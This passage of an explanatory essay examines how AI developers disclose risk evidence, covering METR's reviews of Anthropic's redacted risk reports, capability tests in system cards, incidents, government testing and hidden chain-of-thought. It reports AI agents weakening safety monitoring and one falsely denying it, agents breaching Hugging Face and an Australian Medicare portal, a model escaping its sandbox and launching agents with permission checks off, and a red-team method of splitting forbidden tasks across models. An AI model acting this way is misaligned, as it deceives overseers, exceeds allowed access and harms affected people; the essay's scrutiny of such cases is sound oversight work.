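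- **Materiality:** whether anything the company removed bears on METR's own substantive disagreements with the report.

This materiality test is narrower than the usual one of whether readers needed the missing passage. It covered only points where METR disagreed with Anthropic, so a hidden passage that had persuaded METR to agree might not count as material. METR partly made up for this by saying that the redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions and by marking where hidden material had informed its opinion.

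Anthropic had removed five passages. It labelled four of them "intellectual property protection", and METR accepted that most of their content was Anthropic's intellectual property. One of the four contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety reasons". METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons", which would have made clear that the company was also protecting its own operations.

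METR agreed with Anthropic's decision to withhold all five passages. It judged that publishing them would have done the company some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself.

METR needed the full text to reach these verdicts, because a reader of the redacted version can't tell when a passage labelled as intellectual property contains none. METR's objections were mild, but it wanted to adjust two of the five labels in a report that Anthropic knew METR would check, and labels that nobody checks may well be less accurate.

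### Evidence that never reached the page

A redaction mark shows only that a company wrote something and then removed it. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the Opus 4.6 report, and several of the answers changed METR's assessment. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the answers.

For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic manual check of those. This and other details led METR to downgrade its complaint about the evidence from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said that Opus 4.6 would probably score lower than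 the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect other uncaught errors in the report.

METR published both of these facts, which were not in Anthropic's own report. But METR's reviews did not always make public what Anthropic had left out. METR had asked for more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause in private, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers know that METR found the explanation satisfactory, but they don't know what it is.

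METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. Some of its confidence came from public evidence. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report and published both reviews. METR recommended the review of the February version because that review assessed the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. Publishing both preserved a record of the original faults even if Anthropic later corrected them.

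Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026 relied more heavily on unpublished evidence. It argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. That argument relied substantially on such evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report contained no specific redactions for it to comment on. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished evidence.

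Anthropic had summarised the survey incorrectly, counting one missing answer as negative. METR found the report's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers who judged this report by its redactions would have thought it more open than the sabotage report, which had five.

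### The four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections. They had no right to approve the text, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

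Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of any non-public information. The finished report therefore covers only companies that were willing to stay, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave. Even if no company left, being able to do so without embarrassment gave companies more leverage when asking for changes.

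Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. It said companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text did not mark these removals.

METR openly acknowledged how much it needed the companies' cooperation. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims only when they are unflattering, rather than leaving out all weak claims, tilts a report in the companies' favour. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

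### New terms in October 2026

On 14 October 2026, METR published its approach to risk assessment, under which it keeps the right to tell readers about redactions. It used that right in its November assessment of Anthropic. In the four-company pilot, METR had decided case by case whether a redaction was worth mentioning.

The next day Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk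 analysis.

Five days after the announcement, METR published another review, carried out on older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review of the text. This is reassuring about this document, but not about documents that a company has vetoed, because readers never see those. Removing the veto matters mainly for that reason.

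### The November assessment

METR's most extensive published work inside Anthropic assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews. It took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

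Anthropic supplied measurements from several stages of training, figures for computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and worked from Anthropic's records and what Anthropic's staff said.

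Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, an acceleration of 1.9 would mean that it now rises by 19. The estimates vary with the method:

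| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper. METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

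METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and faster coding does not shorten the wait for a training run to finish.

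Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. METR could tell the public that it had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but it could not show how it had looked for them.

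METR drew up a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can see that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned. METR says it describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant point in the text. But it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide, so the descriptions are incomplete.

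On X, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, repeated the company's argument that the redacted material could speed up other developers. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's argument is plausible for training measurements and forecasts. It may also hold for the bottleneck analysis, since a rival that learned which expected obstacles had not appeared would know where to invest. METR reported the argument without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

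### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could compare the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the private version, which it had also read. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this claim. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

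The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

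Anthropic's public statement that its best estimate was below two was true, since the figure was 1.97. But it would also have been true if the figure had been 1.3, and readers could not tell the difference. The November estimate does not prove the August one wrong, because in August Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR later compared recent progress with the company's own past, so its comparison also included changes unrelated to AI.

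Anthropic had only a weak commercial reason to leave out the uncertainty. A rival might learn something from the indicator or from how Anthropic calculates it, but very little from an admission that the speed-up might exceed two, because it already knew the speed-up was significant. The admission mattered much more to readers trying to judge how close Anthropic was to the warning thresholds in its own policy. In its review of the same report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, so its doubts were about the warning threshold, not an immediate danger.

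To catch omissions of this kind, Anthropic had given one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal documents, code and staff discussions, and asked it whether the draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model began its 24-minute review by disclosing its conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a check is quick and can cover more documents than a few outside reviewers could read. But it isn't independent, and the public still didn't learn how close the private estimate had been to two until METR disclosed it in November.

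### What readers can infer from hidden evidence

The unredacted benchmark analysis puts the acceleration at a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9. METR's overall judgment has nearly the same centre and a similar range, so the redacted evidence seems to have changed the estimate little. Even a reader who distrusts METR entirely could accept from the benchmark analysis that a doubling is plausible.

Readers depend on METR much more for its explanation of the number, because some of the evidence for that explanation is redacted. METR used the evidence to judge whether AI caused most of the acceleration and whether the acceleration will continue, which are the questions that matter most for the future. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the published benchmarks but isn't allowed to make it. That may be right, but METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence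 had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

That caution makes the secrecy a bigger problem. One trustworthy reviewer would be enough if the hidden evidence were a single clear measurement, but when experts can interpret evidence in different ways, other teams might reach different conclusions. At present, nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

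Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the more basic problem is that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can sign off accounts that the public never sees in full because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. AI evaluators have no comparable rules, so their reports are closer to expert opinions, and others need to see the evidence to develop the missing standards.

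Short summaries of a finding also tend to leave out its uncertainty. AP (2026) reported from the assessment that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It did not mention that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks, or that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3. Readers who want to go back to the evidence will find most of the important part missing.

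### More access, on the companies' terms

The best argument for these reviews is that without them the public would have only the company's account. METR disclosed the failed scans of training environments, the miscounted survey answer and the near-doubling behind "not yet by a factor of 2". It also published scores for unreleased models in its assessment. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed. The scores for internal models make that much harder to argue. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in order to get the report at all.

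METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. It found the evidence in the February risk report inadequate, and in November it said it was plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its willingness to publish these doubts is some evidence that its agreement with Anthropic is credible.

But METR can do this work only as long as companies give it access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that even in the November assessment METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. A company can refuse a request, or decline to renew an arrangement after a critical report, without breaking any promise to the public. One reader commented beneath METR's account of the four-company pilot that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Anthropic itself says evaluators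 should not be financially or operationally dependent on the companies they evaluate. METR avoids financial dependence by refusing payment, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

The new terms have made redactions easier to notice, but METR still can't overrule them. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A congressional committee could demand the full assessment even if Anthropic didn't want to share it. If the committee kept the evidence confidential, it could have other experts check METR's interpretation without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors.

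## Dangerous capability tests and incidents: what companies' model reports leave out

METR has checked only a handful of documents, and only when a company gave it access. For most dangerous capability tests, readers have only the developer's own system card. They can spot some omissions, such as a missing human score to compare with the model's, but they can't tell whether the company ran a test and never mentioned it.

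### Two tests in one of Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the public version, blocks more requests about biology and hacking. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-class specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

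One of the CB-2 tests is a puzzle from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed measurement. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. One of the hacking tests uses Firefox 147, an old version of the browser. The model receives a set of known crashes and has to turn one into a working attack, called an exploit, that copies a secret file.

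| | RNA design | Firefox 147 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Above the 75th percentile of human participants at design, and above the 90th at prediction | 245 working exploits in 250 attempts |
| Comparison | 57 people skilled in machine learning for biology, and earlier Claude models | Claude Mythos 5 (221 exploits) and Claude Opus 5 (131) |
| Attempts | Eight per model | Five for each of 50 kinds of crash |
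| Score that counts as notable | Above the 75th percentile, and above the best human | None stated |
| Conditions | Two hours, a graphics processor and a million tokens | Safeguards off, and no browser sandbox to escape |
| Left out | The sequences and what they measure | The prompts and the exploits |

Anthropic says it leaves out the sequences to keep them unpublished, so that a model cannot have been trained on them and a high score reflects skill rather than memory. This is a good reason, since publishing test questions spoils the test, and it has nothing to do with competitors or attackers. But outsiders then have to trust that the questions are well made.

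Anthropic is fairly open about how it drew out the model's abilities. For the expert exercises and the CB-1 tests, it often used an earlier "helpful-only" version, with the training to refuse harmful requests removed, because refusals would have lowered the scores. It says even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also reports weaknesses in its own tests. In one, the model designs DNA fragments meant to evade gene synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five marking criteria for one pathogen out of ten, but Anthropic warns that the automatic marking can reject designs that might work and pass some that would not. In another test, ExploitGym, Anthropic discloses that the model being tested also judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so readers can discount the score accordingly.

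Mythos 5.1 also beat the benchmark in the other automated CB-2 test, which involves predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble, but Anthropic regards both tests as "necessary but insufficient" signs of danger. It judged the model to be below CB-2 mainly because people who worked with it found its ideas unoriginal, its plans too optimistic and its technical estimates unreliable. Biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic does not state what median would have changed its judgment.

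Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about the next card. In an exercise for that version, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that version 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but asks what higher estimate would have crossed it. Even if the estimate had been 30 days, readers would not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic may be withholding its decision rule, or it may never have written one down, in which case a disclosure law could not make the company disclose it.

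### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI announced one of its most alarming test results before the model was on sale. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company had concluded the night before publication that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, a level in its safety framework, in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, confirmed the rating. It said that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

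A company that treated every capability result as a trade secret would not have made that announcement. But it was also good advertising, so it is weaker evidence of candour than an equally prompt announcement of an embarrassing result would be.

The scores themselves are harder to interpret. Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and awards up to 16 "flags" for progress towards a full attack. Anthropic reports three measures for this test. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 flags in uninterrupted attempts and 12.61 when the testing software told it to keep trying after it had stopped early. Across both conditions, it achieved a full attack in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. A score of 100% with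 no further explanation could refer to flags, full attacks, or the best of several attempts. ExploitGym scores also depend on the time limit, and Anthropic ran that test with limits of two and six hours. If the companies report different measures, readers can't compare their models on these tests, even though both have published their results.

OpenAI also changes its cards after publishing them, and it keeps a dated log of changes at the top of the Astra card (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and that an appendix now contained Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix about Dots, its always-on agents. The log lets readers see that a number has changed; otherwise, they could not tell a corrected error from the removal of an awkward passage.

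Google's safety reporting started poorly but has expanded considerably. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics said this broke public commitments it had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). By November it had published a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, hacking, automated AI research and harmful manipulation.

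For its next major model, Google published a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and a report of more than 90 pages, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report has separate parts on weapons and hacking, and each discusses independent outside testing. The part on weapons also considers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. About five pages cover how far AI is speeding up Google's own research, and the first finding is that there is no significant overall acceleration. Anthropic found a speed-up and redacted many of its measurements. A developer that finds no acceleration has fewer valuable methods to protect and less to explain, though the contrast does not prove that either company chose its level of detail to suit the result.

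### A standard for reporting biology tests

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a common format in *STREAM (ChemBio): A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and supplied a three-page template for developers. The format is meant to help companies write clearer reports and help outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail to show that a test was rigorous.

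Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's best performance, what the model scored, what people or other systems scored on the same task, and what the company concluded. Anthropic's account of the RNA puzzle does well on nearly all of these. It is weakest on the company's conclusion, because a reader cannot tell how the score led to the decision.

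STREAM does not require developers to publish hazardous details. For example, a company can describe a question about growing a pathogen as a troubleshooting task for trained virologists, without naming the pathogen or the fault. But readers will find it hard to tell from such a description whether the question is badly written.

Full reporting in a common format would not make companies' tests alike. Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that existing studies of whether AI helps non-experts plan an attack differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they include, what they compare the model with, how they score the work and how they decide that the help is too great. They propose a framework that breaks such a study into steps, including deciding who is eligible to take part and defining the threat. If one company recruits biology graduates and another recruits people who stopped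 studying science at school, a 20-point gain would mean something different in each study.

### What outside graders found

Several groups grade companies on openness or on their safety policies, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

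These percentages measure what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues note that companies may behave better or worse than their documents suggest, and that the scores reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A developer could promise little and still publish excellent test reports. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. A company that sets no measurable limit in its policy can hardly report in its system card how close a model came to reaching one.

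The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic grading of AI developers, measures disclosure more directly. In its 2025 edition, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The lower average probably overstates the decline in transparency, because the graders changed some of the questions and added new companies. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. They have some of the strongest commercial reasons to keep the first two secret, so a low score does not show that a company is hiding dangerous test results.

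The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that includes an indicator on dangerous capability tests. For the July 2025 edition, the institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages in Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, including 36 on severe risks and two on outside evaluations. Page counts are a crude measure, but they show how much of a report depends on the company's own word. In the November edition, the institute noted whether companies described their testing set-up and gave baselines for comparison, which is closer to what readers need.

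None of these graders saw the companies' internal files, so they can mark a report down for a missing baseline but can't detect a test that the report leaves out. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an article on eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, notes that even when the public document is long, the evidence most important to a decision may stay inside the company.

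### Incidents at OpenAI

Companies usually plan when a capability test will end and write it up when they launch the model, but an incident can happen at any time, and a company may need weeks to find out what its model did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. It restarted a large training run on 28 August under new requirements for its training environments. OpenAI said Astra had not been involved.

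Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most from May or June. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News reported. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. The company said it had no satisfying explanation. It deserves credit for publishing a failure it couldn't explain, since it could have waited until it had a better explanation.

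OpenAI handled an incident in Australia much worse. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to a November article in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, its monitoring had failed for about three months. If it knew in June, either someone decided to wait or no one was responsible for telling the victim. Better monitoring would address only the first failure, and a firm deadline for notification only the others. Trade secrecy would be a poor excuse for any of them, because OpenAI could have told the Australian government which portal its agent had entered, when, and what data it had reached without revealing how it trains its models.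 The fear of helping attackers is a reason to delay a public announcement until the vulnerability is fixed, but not to delay telling the owner, who has to fix it.

A useful public account of an incident would give the date, the harm, how the company found out, whom it told and what it changed, but leave out the exact commands the agent used.

Anthropic reports some incidents in its system cards. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the severity as low. By monitoring staff use, Anthropic also found the model working around safety filters, and occasionally launching other agents with their permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The card's summary gives this rate without the total number of monitored completions. The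 rate would mean fewer than 1,000 cases in 10 million completions, but could mean nearly 100,000 in a billion. Anthropic might have a commercial reason to withhold the total, because rivals could use it to judge how heavily its staff use the model, but even a rough figure would let readers estimate the maximum number of cases.

Incident reports can change a company's estimate of danger. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing uncertainty created by recent disclosures about how models behaved in hacking tests.

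### Tests that governments keep to themselves

Government testers could confidentially check what companies will not publish and tell the public whether the companies' conclusions hold, but they publish little about individual American models.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of that work, is its first public analysis of the trends it has seen. Trends show where the technology is heading, but someone who wants to check a particular system card needs the results for that model. Some of these results reach the public through the developers. Mowshowitz's review of the system card for Mythos 5.2, for instance, has a section on the institute's testing. In such cases, readers learn what a government tester found from a system card written by the company whose model was tested.

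In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek releases its model weights, so the centre could test the models without the company's permission. American developers keep the weights of their best models private, and a tester who needs their cooperation has to accept their terms.

In August 2026 the White House said it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the hacking risks of advanced models, but did not plan to release the details, Semafor reported. The government is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Safety advocates objected to the secrecy, which is awkward for the government because it does not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

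Semafor's columnist thought the critics were worrying about the wrong thing. The columnist argued that there is not yet much of a method to hide, because the science is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s. In the columnist's view, the scheme's real use is to give the government early notice of abilities that matter for attack and defence, and the government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway.

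Both points may be right, but they have different implications for secrecy. If the method is immature, publishing it could let outside experts help improve it. If the purpose is intelligence, the results deserve protection, but then the scheme gives the public no assurance that a model is safe, and nobody should claim that it does. Secrecy can also stop companies from training their models to pass a test, but that argument is weaker here because the White House discussed the framework with two of the companies it would apply to. Those two may know a good deal about the test, while their smaller competitors and the public know almost nothing.

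The government could publish an outline of its tests and keep the tasks secret. It could name the models it tested, the kinds of ability it looked for, the official who decides, and what happens if a model does badly. Semafor reported that people familiar with the plan told Politico it would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper software. The public needed to know that limit, and publishing it does not help hackers.

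### How far the fear of attackers justifies secrecy

Some of the material behind a system card is clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's red-teaming exercises, where experts probe a model for harmful uses, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked with Mythos 5.1 to develop scenarios for catastrophic attacks, and judged the results largely feasible. A full record of those sessions would be close to a collection of vetted plans. Even a part that looks harmless could help an attacker who lacks only one step. Publication cannot be undone, so a careful company should hold back a passage when it is unsure whether the passage is safe.

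Companies can often describe a danger without giving readers the means to cause it. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack the safeguards on Fable 5.1. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, they split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts without telling Fable the target or the aim. In four of those sessions, they obtained an exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic published these results and the general method, but not the requests themselves. This helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn to watch for tasks split across several conversations and models, and people have long known that they can break a task into parts.

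A company that calls a test score too dangerous to publish now has to explain why its competitors published theirs. OpenAI announced its critical rating, and Anthropic reported 245 successful attacks on Firefox in 250 attempts. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about commitments, arguing that once one company adopts a practice, others find it harder to call it impractical. The argument does not extend to every detail, since a biology score may carry more risk than a hacking score. In hacking, the software maker can repair the flaw, as Mozilla did in Firefox 148.

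The larger difficulty is that companies explain redactions in vague language. When Anthropic explains in the Mythos 5.1 card why it does not think AI has doubled the pace of its research, it refers readers to internal measures in its August risk report, many of which it redacted as "sensitive". Those measures are sensitive mainly for commercial reasons, but a reader who has just read 20 pages on pathogens might not realize this. A company could use the same word for a virology protocol, a forecast of its own progress or a chart it finds embarrassing.

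A developer could remove much of this doubt by giving a specific reason for each important gap, as Anthropic did for the five redactions in its sabotage report. It might say it left out the test questions because they would help an attacker, the sequences because publication would spoil the test, and the computing figures because rivals would use them. An outsider with the full text could then check these explanations, as METR did with those five. The company would give up very little, because saying that it omitted "computing figures" reveals almost nothing about the figures.

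## Hidden reasoning and interpretability tools: sharing the means of inspecting a model

A system card reports what a model did in its tests. To find out why, or whether the model behaved well only because it detected the test, researchers have to read its reasoning or examine its internal computations, and developers control access to both.

### OpenAI hides o1's reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Users saw only a model-written summary of that text. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had decided to hide the chain of thought after weighing several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It admitted that hiding the text had disadvantages.

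OpenAI had a monitoring reason for hiding the chain of thought as well as a commercial one. A chain of thought helps a monitor only if it shows how the model reached its answer. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning polite and within policy, the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while still planning something unacceptable. OpenAI wanted to avoid such training, but without it the reasoning could contain things the company would not want a customer to read, and hiding the reasoning removed the pressure to train them out.

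That is a good reason to keep raw reasoning out of a consumer product, but a poor one for withholding it from a safety researcher who has promised confidentiality. OpenAI did not say how much weight each factor carried, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have hidden the reasoning for safety reasons alone. Customers also had to pay for reasoning they could not see, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found frustrating.

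### Why visible reasoning is expensive

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Suppose a rival sends 100,000 hard programming problems to a leading model, saves the replies, and trains a smaller model to produce the same replies. If the replies contain only finished programs, the smaller model has to learn how to get from the problem to the program without seeing the steps. If they include the reasoning, it can imitate each step, including the failed approaches and the checks that exposed them. The rival then gets, for the price of the queries, reasoning that the leading developer paid for a lot of training to produce.

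OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and the students that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from high-level summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Showing users a summary instead of the exact reasoning therefore protects something of value.

Rivals also seem to be trying to obtain hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an effort to extract it that had begun by the first week of July. According to OpenAI, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used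 in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that it offered no hard evidence. O'Shei reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In 2024 OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for keeping its models' reasoning hidden. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November 2026, presents distillation as a safety issue. A student model can pick up skills such as offensive hacking, and a rival that copies the skills may not copy the safeguards. This concern is fair, and it also justifies the same secrecy that protects OpenAI's revenue. Neither reason justifies withholding the reasoning text from someone who has no model to train, such as a university researcher, provided that person can keep it secure.

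### Who can read the reasoning now

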